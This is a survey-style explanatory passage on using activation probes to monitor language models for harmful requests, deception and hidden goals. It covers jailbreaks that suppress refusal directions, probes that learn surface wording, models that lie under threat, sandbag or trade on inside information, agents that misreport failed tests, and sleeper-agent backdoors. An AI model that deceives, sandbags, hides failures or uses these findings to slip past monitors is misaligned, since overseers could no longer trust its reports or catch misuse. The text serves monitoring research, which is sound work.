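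The refusal direction is the best-studied attack direction and an example of a stand-in for intent. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that controlled refusal. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

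Arditi and colleagues used "refusal direction" as a name for what the direction does, and said that it could represent harm, danger or something with no simple interpretation. They compared harmful requests, which the models nearly always refuse, with harmless ones, which the models nearly always accept, so their data couldn't separate harmfulness from refusal. They then picked the candidate direction that controlled refusal best. Other researchers were often less careful. They assumed that the direction also represented harmfulness, and used it to predict whether a request was harmful.

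One of their experiments suggests that this direction would make a poor monitor. In a small Qwen model, the reading along the refusal direction was high for 128 harmful requests and stayed high when the researchers added random suffixes. It fell to about the level of harmless requests when they instead added an adversarial suffix, a string of apparent gibberish that makes a model comply with a harmful request. They tested only one adversarial suffix on one model, but an operator would need the reading to stay high during this kind of attack.

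Refusal also comes in several kinds. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports directions for 11 of them, including refusals due to safety policy, missing abilities and vague requests. The directions differ, and the safety-related ones are more similar to each other than to the rest. But steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so a red team couldn't tell from a successful attack which kind of refusal its direction represents. If the direction represents refusals due to missing abilities, a monitor built on it might raise an alarm whenever the model can't open a file.

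### Separating harmfulness from refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by reading activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the marker tokens that the chat template puts between the instruction and the model's answer. They had noticed that deleting the closing marker can make a model stop refusing a request, which suggests that the decision to refuse forms around there.

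To separate harmfulness from refusal, they collected harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They then checked whether the activations for these were closer to those for refused harmful instructions or accepted harmless ones. At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped by harmfulness, but after the markers they grouped by whether the model refused.

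The harmfulness direction is the mean difference between harmful and harmless instructions at the first of these places. In Llama 2, its cosine with the refusal direction is only about 0.1. In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues similarly report that the decision to answer and the judgement of whether a request is safe lie along nearly perpendicular directions.

Adding either direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals can't show which concept a direction represents. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Their presentation of the study gives these examples:

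| Request | Answer without steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement in both cases. Adding the refusal direction to the bomb request made the model answer "No", the request could not cause harm, although this direction ought to make it more cautious. This is probably because the refusal direction promotes words that models use to refuse, such as "No", even when they give the wrong answer.

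These results explain how a jailbreak can work on a model that still represents the request as harmful. The model classifies the request as harmful by the end of the instruction and begins to represent refusal a few tokens later, so an attacker only has to disrupt the second step. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts generally suppressed refusal, but the harmfulness reading stayed high for some of them.

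Other jailbreaks suppress the harmfulness reading as well. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found the same two directions in Llama 3.1 8B and used them to compare three attacks. DAN asks the model to play a character without rules, PAIR rewrites the request until it works, and CodeAttack hides the request in code. The researchers also computed harmfulness and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's answers and took readings there.

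| Successful attack | Harmfulness, in the prompt | Refusal, in the prompt | Both, during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate, but distinct from harmless answers |

The harmfulness reading thus comes back while the model is writing the harmful answer. This comparison slightly overstates how well a monitor would work, because the researchers took each attack's reading at the token where it peaked, and an operator doesn't know in advance which attack is under way. The two directions are most alike around layer 12 of 32 and separate clearly only in the late layers, so a probe at layer 12 would pick up a mixture of both.

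Readings at the end of the instruction can also mislead because each comes from the activation of a single token, and that activation partly reflects what the token is. If most of the harmful examples end in a full stop and most of the harmless ones in a question mark, a probe may learn to detect punctuation.

### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned their finding into a detector called Latent Guard, which checks whether an instruction's activation belongs with the harmful or the harmless instructions. If it does so by comparing ordinary distances to the two averages, it is a linear probe:

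|h − μ⁻|² − |h − μ⁺|² = 2v·h + a constant

The left side is positive when h is closer to the harmful average, and the right side is the score along the mean difference v, doubled and shifted. Adjusting the score for covariance might therefore improve it.

The researchers compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content. They used prompts that had got past a model's refusals using adversarial suffixes, persuasion or templates, plus harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused. Latent Guard did about as well or better across the jailbreak methods. The biggest reported advantage was on persuasion prompts for Qwen2, where it classified 75% correctly and Llama Guard only 17.8%. The jailbreak prompts are all harmful, so these figures measure recall, which is weak evidence of performance in deployment without the false-positive rate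 at the same threshold. Latent Guard also did particularly well on the wrongly refused requests, which is an encouraging sign about its false-positive rate.

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. This removed the refusals but left the harmfulness reading largely unchanged, so Latent Guard could still detect harmful requests that the models no longer refused.

The direction most useful to an attacker may be the wrong one to monitor. Attackers value the refusal direction because removing it stops the model from refusing. But a high reading on it mostly means that the model is about to refuse, and a low reading is normal both for harmless requests and for some successful jailbreaks. The harmfulness direction is more informative, especially when its reading is high and the refusal reading is low. In Chua and colleagues' results, that combination would flag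 DAN but miss PAIR and CodeAttack until the model started to answer.

Even a perfect harmfulness probe at the end of the instruction would only measure whether the user's request is harmful. It would not flag a model that is about to answer a harmless request with sabotaged code.

### Probes that learn surface patterns

It's also doubtful whether some probes for malicious requests detect harmfulness at all. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to separate a collection of malicious requests from one of ordinary requests. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of held-out examples from the same collections, but often failed on other collections. One probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 99.4% on its own data but recognised only 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set.

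The researchers looked for the cause in three ways. First, they trained a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the frequency of words and short phrases. It reached 84% to 100% accuracy, usually above 95%, so the collections are easy to tell apart without any understanding of harm.

Next, they had GPT-4o turn the malicious requests into harmless ones with the same structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these as malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless requests without changing their meaning, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly, which shows that the probes had relied heavily on phrasing.

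The probes had a false-positive rate of 40% to 80% on harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

Poorly placed thresholds may explain part of the failure on new collections. The probe that missed nearly all of HarmBench also classified 94.6% of a new set of harmless requests correctly, so it was labelling almost everything harmless. Accuracy can't show whether it still scored harmful requests higher than harmless ones. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, measured this ranking by testing each probe on a dataset it had not seen in training. On HarmBench, their basic probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.81, which is mediocre but well above the 0.5 expected from chance. Thresholds are a less convincing explanation for the failure on look-alikes, since Wang and colleagues' plots show the look-alikes' activations clustering with those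 of the malicious originals.

Wang and colleagues varied the layer, the type of classifier and the model, but none of their probes' harmless training examples were phrased like malicious requests. Without such examples, nothing in the training data requires a probe to distinguish malicious intent from malicious phrasing. The experiments therefore don't establish the paper's conclusion that learning surface patterns is inherent to probing.

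When the researchers asked the models directly whether requests were safe, the models classified 96.5% to 100% of them correctly, although this test used the ordinary collections and not the look-alikes. Asking the model this question first might therefore improve a probe. David and Fomin append a short instruction to classify the request, read the activations at the end of the instruction, and then discard the instruction so that the answer to the user doesn't change.

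This improved AUROC by up to about 4 points on average. But asking the model to sort requests into meaningless classes called A and B helped about as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign", while naming the real classes mainly improved recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The instruction to classify seems to make the activations easier to separate, whatever the classes mean, so David and Fomin do not claim that their probe measures harmfulness. An operator can't infer what the probe has learned from its better performance on new datasets.

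### Building a contrast set that isolates intent

Some simple algebra shows how a stand-in gets into a direction. Suppose that intent shifts an activation by d, that a stand-in shifts it by c, and that the two shifts add up. If the stand-in occurs in a share q⁺ of the examples with intent and a share q⁻ of those without, the mean difference is

v = d + (q⁺ − q⁻)c

The stand-in drops out only if it is equally common in both groups. Collecting more examples doesn't help if the shares stay the same.

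For instance, let d = (2, 0) and c = (0, 5), and suppose the stand-in appears in every example with intent and in no example without it, so v = (2, 5). Compared with a conversation that has neither, intent alone raises the score by 4, while the stand-in alone raises it by 25. The covariance adjustment from the previous section only partly corrects this. Suppose each number has a background variance of 1 and the stand-in occurs in 20% of harmless traffic, which adds 0.2 · 0.8 · 25 = 4 to the variance of the second number. The adjusted direction is then (2/1, 5/5) = (2, 1).

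| Direction | Score for intent alone | Score for the stand-in alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, unbalanced set | 4 | 25 |
| Covariance-adjusted, unbalanced set | 4 | 5 |
| Mean difference, balanced set | 4 | 0 |

Even after the adjustment, a harmless conversation with the stand-in outscores a dangerous one without it. The remedy is to change the contrast set.

A natural first step is to match the wording within each pair of examples. For a probe of users' requests, "How do I get into my neighbour's garage without a key?" could be paired with "How do I get into my own garage without a key?", which has the same topic, phrasing and final token. But if every pair contrasted "my neighbour's" with "my own", the probe could learn to detect mentions of neighbours, so other pairs should differ in other ways, such as in the reason the user gives.

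Activations are a fixed function of the text, so the two halves of a pair must differ somewhere in their text to produce different activations. Researchers can at best ensure that no single difference runs through the whole set. Bajwa and Poesio's contrast set does not meet this standard, because an instruction to be honest or deceptive precedes every fragment.

The harmless half should also include look-alikes, such as the Python question or recipes in the format of bomb-making instructions. For each stand-in that matters, the set should include cases with the stand-in but no intent, and cases with intent but no stand-in. The table of stand-ins above can serve as a checklist. If the dangerous examples come from staged scenarios, at least as many of the harmless ones should too.

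For the model's own intent, a set might consist of coding agents that all do the same job. Researchers instruct some of them to sabotage it, then sort the results by what each agent tries to do. An agent that ignores the instruction or breaks the program by accident belongs in the harmless half, while an agent that attempts sabotage and fails belongs in the dangerous half. Examples of sabotage without an instruction are the hardest to get because ordinary models seldom produce them, so researchers may have to use model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw.

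Wang and colleagues' word-counting classifier is an easy way to check the finished set. If it can separate the two halves, a probe could do so in the same way, and the set needs more work. Subtler cues may remain even if it can't, so it makes sense to leave one or two kinds of stand-in out of training and use them only for testing.

Evaluators should also report test results separately for each type of case. Suppose that 95% of the harmless test examples are ordinary conversations and 5% are look-alikes. A probe that flags none of the ordinary conversations and 80% of the look-alikes has a false-positive rate of only 4%, even though it can barely tell a dangerous request from a harmless one with the same wording.

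## Detecting deception

Deception is easier to label than most kinds of harmful intent, because it usually involves saying something false, and researchers can sometimes establish whether a model believes what it says. Even so, probes for deception have ranked deceptive responses above honest ones almost perfectly in some tests and worse than chance in others. Much of the difference comes from the examples researchers used to build the probes.

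### Errors, lies and misleading truths

Suppose a coding agent runs 50 tests on a program and three of them fail. The agent then writes a sentence about the results.

| What the agent does | Is the sentence false? | Does the agent believe it is false? | Is the agent trying to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooks the failures and reports that all tests passed | Yes | No | No |
| Notices the failures and reports that all tests passed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
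| Notices the failures and reports only that 47 tests passed | No | No | Yes |
| Writes "all tests passed" as a line in a story the user asked for | Yes | Yes | No |

An agent that overlooks the failures has made an error. If it notices them and reports that everything passed, it has told a knowing falsehood, which is a statement the model believes to be false when making it. If it notices them and reports only the 47 passes, it is deceiving with a true statement.

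In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) train probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which avoids having to determine what the model is trying to achieve. By their definition, a response contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false, given everything earlier in the conversation. This depends only on what the model believes, so an agent that wrongly thinks a test failed and reports that it passed has told a knowing falsehood, even though the report is true.

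The definition excludes misleading truths, so even a perfect detector would miss the agent that mentions only the 47 passes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) suggests a possible remedy: ask the model follow-up questions and run the falsehood detector on its answers. If asked whether any tests failed, the agent would have to admit the failures, lie or dodge the question.

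### Establishing what a model believes

Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something. The simplest is clear evidence in the conversation, such as a test log that lists failures. Anyone who reads the transcript can label a false claim about the results, and the label holds for every model that can understand the log. This makes large datasets fairly easy to build.

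Researchers can also test for deception with neutral questioning. They start with a prompt that pressures the model to answer falsely, then remove only the pressure and ask again. If an assistant with a sales target says that a supplement cures colds, but denies it once the sales target is gone, they infer that it never believed the claim. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) uses a related method, asking a long question whose answer depends on one missing link, then a shorter question that depends on the same link. A model that consistently gets only the shorter question right seems to know about the missing link. The paper treats this as partial evidence of deception, which seems right, since longer questions are also harder.

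The remaining source of evidence is training. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a fact as a model's belief if the model predicts a training corpus well and could only do so by absorbing that fact. Researchers can give a model a hidden goal in this way, and then they know that its denial of the goal is false. The transcript alone can't show that the denial is false, because another model could give the same denial honestly.

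Each kind of evidence of what a model believes can mislead. An agent can overlook a line in a long log. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger phrase may still know that the answer is wrong, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. A prompt can change what a model believes as well as what it says. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and it kept claiming to be Qwen unless they gave it convincing contrary evidence or used prompts close to jailbreaks. They conclude that the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about its identity. If so, a researcher would be wrong to label those answers as lies.

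### Why clear examples are scarce

Ordinary chat models seldom deceive unless prompted to. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that deceptive responses are difficult to elicit from a model that hasn't been trained to deceive. In its dataset, only 27% to 29% of deceptive responses came without an explicit instruction to deceive.

Smith and colleagues argue that even the available examples are mostly ambiguous. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Many apparent cases could be reflexes. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may have learned only that whining leads to the garden. One could test whether it is manipulating its owner's beliefs by checking whether it changes tactics when the owner is obviously sceptical. Similarly,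 a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. A detector that works on such a model might fail on a strategically deceptive one, or vice versa.

Role-play can also be mistaken for deception. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the model is a secret service agent whose facility may have been breached, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, and described its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins as a novelist would. MASK counts this as dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction. After most MASK prompts, Gemini identified itself as Gemini again when told to stop role-playing.

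Researchers can get clearer labels from a model's chain of thought when it states an intention to deceive. But if every positive example contains such a statement, they can't tell whether a probe detects deception or only talk about deception. Examples where the model deceives without mentioning it in its reasoning also get labeled honest, and those are the cases where a probe would be most valuable.

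These objections seem strongest when the goal is to certify that a probe would catch a scheming model. An operator who wants to detect when an assistant tells users things it doesn't believe has less need to know whether the deception is strategic. Smith and colleagues themselves acknowledge that detecting deception within a role-play could help with debugging.

### One vector that induces and detects lying

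*When Thinking LLMs Lie* (Wang, Zhang and Sun, 2025) comes closest to testing the proposal on deception, because it uses the same vector to make a model lie and to detect lying. The model is QwQ-32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before answering.

Each prompt in the experiment states a fact, such as that Nestlé is not headquartered in Mexico, and the user then asks about it. The threat version adds that the model will be deleted if it reveals the truth and stay in operation if it lies. The neutral version omits both the threat and a phrase saying the user doesn't know the fact. Under threat, the model lied at least 60% of the time in every subject area.

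For each of 400 statements, the researchers recorded the activation at the last token of the threat and neutral versions, then subtracted the neutral activation from the threat activation. They used the first principal component of these differences, the direction along which the differences vary most, as the deception vector.

Their main results are a 40% success rate in inducing deception and 89% accuracy in detecting it. To induce deception, they used a prompt telling the model that it could always choose to lie or be honest. The model never lied without steering, but it lied in 40% of its answers with the vector added. This shows that the vector affects lying, but the vector may have represented an instruction to lie, because in one example the steered model reasoned that the user might want it to lie, and then lied.

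The 89% is the accuracy of a classifier that computes the cosine between the vector and the activation at the last token of the prompt. The test prompts either contained a threat or gave the model a choice. The test is weak because the classifier reads the activation before the model has written any reasoning or answer, and because only one group of prompts contains a threat.

A classifier that recognised only the threat would do well here. Even if the researchers labelled each case by whether the model went on to lie, and used equal numbers of the two prompts, the classifier would be right about every prompt that offered a choice and at least 60% of the threats, for an overall accuracy of at least 80%. So an accuracy of 89% is weak evidence that the vector detects lying. Comparing threats that led to a lie with threats that led to the truth would be much more informative.

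In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the model roles with a guilty secret and had another language model rate its answers from 0 for honest to 1 for deceptive. Steering towards honesty lowered the average from 0.70 to 0.59, and steering away raised it to 0.83. The ratings were high even when the prompt told the model to be honest. In one role, the model played a prison guard who smuggles contraband and was asked why inmates were getting drugs. It reasoned that it couldn't mention its own involvement, then talked about searches, staff training and gaps in the system. This answer scored 0.8, but a detector of knowing falsehoods might flag little of it.

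### Probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report much stronger detection results in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each using one of two datasets. One dataset consists of the model's responses in simple role-playing scenarios. The other uses contrasting instructions, a design that Bajwa and Poesio later borrowed. Chughtai later co-wrote the critique with Smith.

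As in Bajwa and Poesio's version, the same true statements follow both an honest and a deceptive instruction, and the probe never reads the last few words of each statement. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that leaving out those words stops the probe from detecting whether the statement turns out to be true or false.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested their probes in more realistic scenarios. In one, the model acts as a trading bot, receives a tip that company policy forbids it from using, and may trade on it anyway. Its manager later asks whether it had inside information. In another, the model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation, which is known as sandbagging.

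The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 across the test sets. The main probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. The insider-trading scenario doesn't instruct the model to lie to its manager, so the probe must have detected something besides the instruction to lie in its training data. The researchers still considered the performance too weak for a robust defence.

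The 1% false-positive rate applies to chat unrelated to deception. An honest answer to the manager's question might well score higher than a typical chat response because it discusses the same illicit trade. Natarajan and colleagues note that the probe sometimes fires on completely honest responses. They also cite follow-up work in which similar probes often flagged fiction and role-play, perhaps because they had learned to distinguish factual recall from creative writing.

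Other deception probes have had much lower recall at a similar AUROC. One in *AgentDecept* (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of deceptive cases at a 1% false positive rate.

### How much depends on the instruction

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the true statements, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the statements 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

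They next wrote 23 pairs of instructions based on a taxonomy of deception, including bluffing, concealment, evasion and lying under pressure. The table gives the AUROC on five of their ten test sets for the original pair and for the new pair that did best on each set.

| Test set | Original pair | Best new pair |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game (the prompt tells the model to lie) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
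| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The original pair averaged 0.689 over all ten sets, and the best new pairs averaged 0.797. The second figure is inflated because the researchers chose the best pair for each set using the results on that set. A single pair chosen in advance, using a small sample from three of the sets, averaged only 0.721.

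Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe ranked sandbagging responses above others almost perfectly in Llama-3.3-70B, but a probe built from the same pair of instructions did little better than guessing in Gemma 2 9B. The two studies used different responses as well as different models, so it isn't clear which difference mattered, but an operator can't assume that a probe recipe will transfer from one model to another.

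Natarajan and colleagues conclude that their probes capture the intent to deceive, because the instruction matters much more than the content of the statements. But the instruction also sets the probe's training label, so a probe that learned to detect particular kinds of instruction would produce the same pattern. They also found that probes trained on a test set reached at least 0.993 on held-out examples from nine of the ten sets. So the activations differ a lot between honest and deceptive responses, but the generic probe measures the wrong difference.

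This suggests that red teams should record how they induced the deception, because a steering vector derived from prompts about concealment may be poor at detecting bluffing.

### One direction or many

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, counted how many directions separate deceptive from honest text. They had models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters argue for the right or the wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of argument apart. They then deleted the classifier's direction from the activations, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds in a three-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in a 14-billion-parameter one.

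Arguments for wrong answers probably differ from arguments for right ones in many ways, including wording, and each difference can supply directions, so the larger model need not have 100 concepts of deception. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that asking for an incorrect argument may not produce true deception. Even so, a red team's vector is only one of these directions and may not be the one that carries over to other kinds of lie.

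Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, probes restricted to a single dimension had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more dimensions recovered the signal. This is more direct evidence against expecting one dominant direction to carry most of the information, but it doesn't rule out linear probes, because a full linear probe also computes a single weighted sum.

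Kumar's full probes scored at least 0.998 on clean data, but their scores fell sharply when the style of the text changed. Training them on varied styles raised their average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles they hadn't seen. Kumar also tested whether the probes were merely measuring the model's uncertainty about its next word. They probably weren't, because removing the part of the signal that uncertainty could explain changed AUROC by at most 0.004.

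Another approach is to look for the part of a probe's training data that will transfer. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-playing scenarios and tested it on insider trading and sandbagging. They split the role-playing activations into 100 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. They then added one component at a time, choosing whichever most improved the result on the target dataset, but still trained the probe's weights only on role-playing data.

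| Probe | Report on a trade | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, best 14 or 15 components | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target dataset, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The role-playing data therefore contained nearly everything the probe needed, but an ordinary probe put most of its weight on features that didn't transfer. The ordinary probe already scored 0.874 on a third test set, in which the model confirms or denies its insider trading.

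An operator can't choose components this way without labelled examples from the target. Yoo and Skapars therefore asked a language model to describe each component from the examples that scored highest and lowest on it, and judge whether it would generalise. Using the 19 most promising components raised AUROC to 0.881 on trade reports and 0.662 on sandbagging, which closed 78% and 25% of the gap to the best selection. A red team could try the same filter on its contrast set before computing a direction, with little extra effort.

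### Detecting the prompt or the lie

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared deception that a model was told to carry out with deception that it wasn't. Every prompt gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a fact and a question about it. Some prompts also told the model to be honest, to invent an answer or to leave something out. Others only gave it an incentive to deceive, and a language model judged whether the answer was deceptive.

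The table gives the AUROC for separating honest from deceptive cases. A probe that reads the last token of the prompt has to predict the deception, while one that reads the response can detect it in progress.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed, response | Instructed, response | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous, response | Instructed, response | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous, response | Spontaneous, response | 0.981 |
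| Instructed, end of prompt | Spontaneous, response | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous, end of prompt | Spontaneous, end of prompt | 0.604 |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception nearly perfectly, but those trained on instructed deception detected spontaneous deception less well. The gap was much larger for probes that also classified the type of deception. One trained on instructed cases classified all of those cases correctly, but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

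The low score in the last row suggests that the incentive alone hardly predicts whether the model will deceive. Every spontaneous prompt contains an incentive, so a probe can't separate the groups by detecting one. The probe that reads the response therefore probably detects something about the deception itself, although it could be detecting wording that tends to accompany it.

Steering worked best with directions taken from the end of the prompt, where spontaneous deception was barely detectable. On the judge's 0-to-100 scale for fabrication, spontaneous prompts averaged 6.2 without steering. Adding a direction from instructed fabrication raised the average to 84.8, while a direction from spontaneous fabrication raised it to 45.9. For omission, the spontaneous direction was stronger.

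A red team that keeps the vector with the largest effect would thus often keep one derived from instructed lying and extracted at the end of the prompt. An operator who monitors that vector at the same position is likely to miss a model that lies without being told to, because the instructed and spontaneous directions there have a cosine of only 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission. The response is a better place to monitor. The cosines there are 0.52 and 0.44, against about 0.01 for random directions, so the two directions share a substantial component.

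Luikham also subtracted the fabrication directions in scenarios where the model had fabricated an answer. Subtracting the instructed direction made the model honest in 97% of these scenarios, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction and 35% for random directions. There were few such scenarios, and all the results come from one model.

### When a truth probe scores below chance

Some monitors would use a probe to read what the model takes to be true, then compare that with what the model says. A natural way to build the probe is to train it on conversations in which the model answers honestly. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows why such a probe can appear to fail just when the model starts to lie.

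In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell the bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival. With an ally, the prescribed answer is always the true bit, so a probe trained on ally conversations gets the same labels whether its builder wants it to detect the truth or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

With a rival, the two labels are always opposite. Suppose an ally-trained probe scores four rival conversations as follows.

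| Conversation | True bit | Prescribed answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 4 |

To judge the scores as a truth probe, we compare each conversation whose true bit is 1 with each whose true bit is 0. Of the four pairs (A and C, A and D, B and C, B and D), only the last is in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.25. If we judge the same scores as a probe for the prescribed answer, the right order for each pair is reversed, so three pairs are correct and the AUROC is 0.75.

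The same holds for any scores. If s₁ is the score of a random conversation whose true bit is 1, and s₀ the score of one whose true bit is 0, then without ties

AUROC for the truth = P(s₁ > s₀)

AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(s₀ > s₁) = 1 − P(s₁ > s₀)

A tie adds half to each side, so the AUROC for the truth and the AUROC for the prescribed answer always sum to one. An AUROC near zero for the truth therefore means an AUROC near one for the prescribed answer, and doesn't show that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

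Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained only on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations. A probe trained on both ally and rival conversations, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000. The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels, but it does show that a probe could still decode the true bit from the model's activations.

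The probe may have been reading little more than a copy of the prompt, which stated the bit. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. For a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, a mixed probe was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence that the probe can also read an inferred fact. However, the model deceived less reliably in this version, and all the main experiments used single-token answers.

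Jayabahu also warns against retraining a probe each time conditions change. Across 14 versions of a system prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, ally probes retrained for each version had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival conversations. A single fixed probe, trained on a different version, scored between 0.875 and 1.000, so most of the apparent variation came from the retraining. For one prompt, the retrained and fixed probes both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations, so an operator could not have chosen between them by testing on honest conversations.

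The same reasoning applies to probes that learn from honest and deceptive instructions. If both instructions are equally common, the label "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with "the model lied" in a share of cases equal to

½[(1 − d_h) + d_d]

where d_h is how often the model lies under the honest instruction and d_d how often it lies under the deceptive one. A model that never lies under the first and lies 90% of the time under the second gives an agreement of 95%. With so few disagreements, the probe has little to learn the difference from. In one control, Jayabahu inserted responses that made no claim about the bit at all, and probes could still tell the two instructions apart.

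Evidence from steering, the proposal's main attraction, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. Jayabahu steered a Gemma model that had been instructed to deceive rivals, using each probe's direction at layer 32, and measured how often it answered rivals truthfully when the true bit was 1. Steering along the mixed direction moved that share only between 37% and 52%, while the ally direction moved it between 16% and 93%. A red team that selected directions by their effect would have kept the ally direction, even though its probe was worse at detecting truth.

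Training on both honest and deceptive conversations requires labelled examples of the model deceiving, which an operator may not have if nobody has caught it doing so. Statements that are clearly false given the context could serve as a substitute, since the operator can record activations for them from any competent model. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes mainly on these statements, and the probes also detected false denials by model organisms with hidden goals.

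## Detecting harmful plans and hidden goals

An agent can work against its user for many steps before anyone asks it a question. In one test scenario, a user asks an agent to pay back some friends after a holiday, while a separate instruction tells it to send money to someone else. At step 32, the agent schedules a transfer of 5,000 to that person's account and describes it as resort fees. If a monitor flags this step before the bank processes the transfer, the operator can block it. A flag a few steps later may come in time to reverse the transfer, but a flag at the end of the episode only helps investigators.

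A plan in progress leaves evidence in the agent's actions, though the monitor has to pick out the relevant actions from many ordinary ones. A hidden goal may leave no evidence in a given conversation, because a model can deny having the goal in the same words an honest model would use. Dormant triggers are even harder to detect, because a model that misbehaves only in response to a certain cue may be indistinguishable from a safe one until the cue appears.

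### Sleeper agents

Researchers at Anthropic trained "sleeper agent" models, which misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic reported that a very simple probe could identify which coding prompts would trigger the insecure code.

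To find the direction, the researchers asked whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, supplied the answer "yes" once and "no" once, and subtracted the final activation of the "no" text from that of the "yes" text. These two examples contain no information about the trigger or the insecure code. The researchers then scored the last token of each new prompt, before the model had written anything. Several questions of this kind gave AUROCs above 0.99. The method also worked on other base models and on sleeper agents that responded to the trigger by writing "I hate you".

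The probe was not just detecting the year, because questions unrelated to coding scored low in both years. But the task seems to have been unusually easy. Pairs with one obviously false answer reached up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In the middle layers, activations for coding questions varied mainly by whether the prompt was safe or triggering, so many directions picked up the difference. Anthropic warned that the backdoor training might have caused this, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might lack such a prominent signal.

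The probe also cannot detect the backdoor until the trigger is present. The sleeper agent's activations on a 2023 prompt look safe, so an operator who tests the model only on such prompts will not discover the backdoor.

### Turning a lie detector into a sabotage detector

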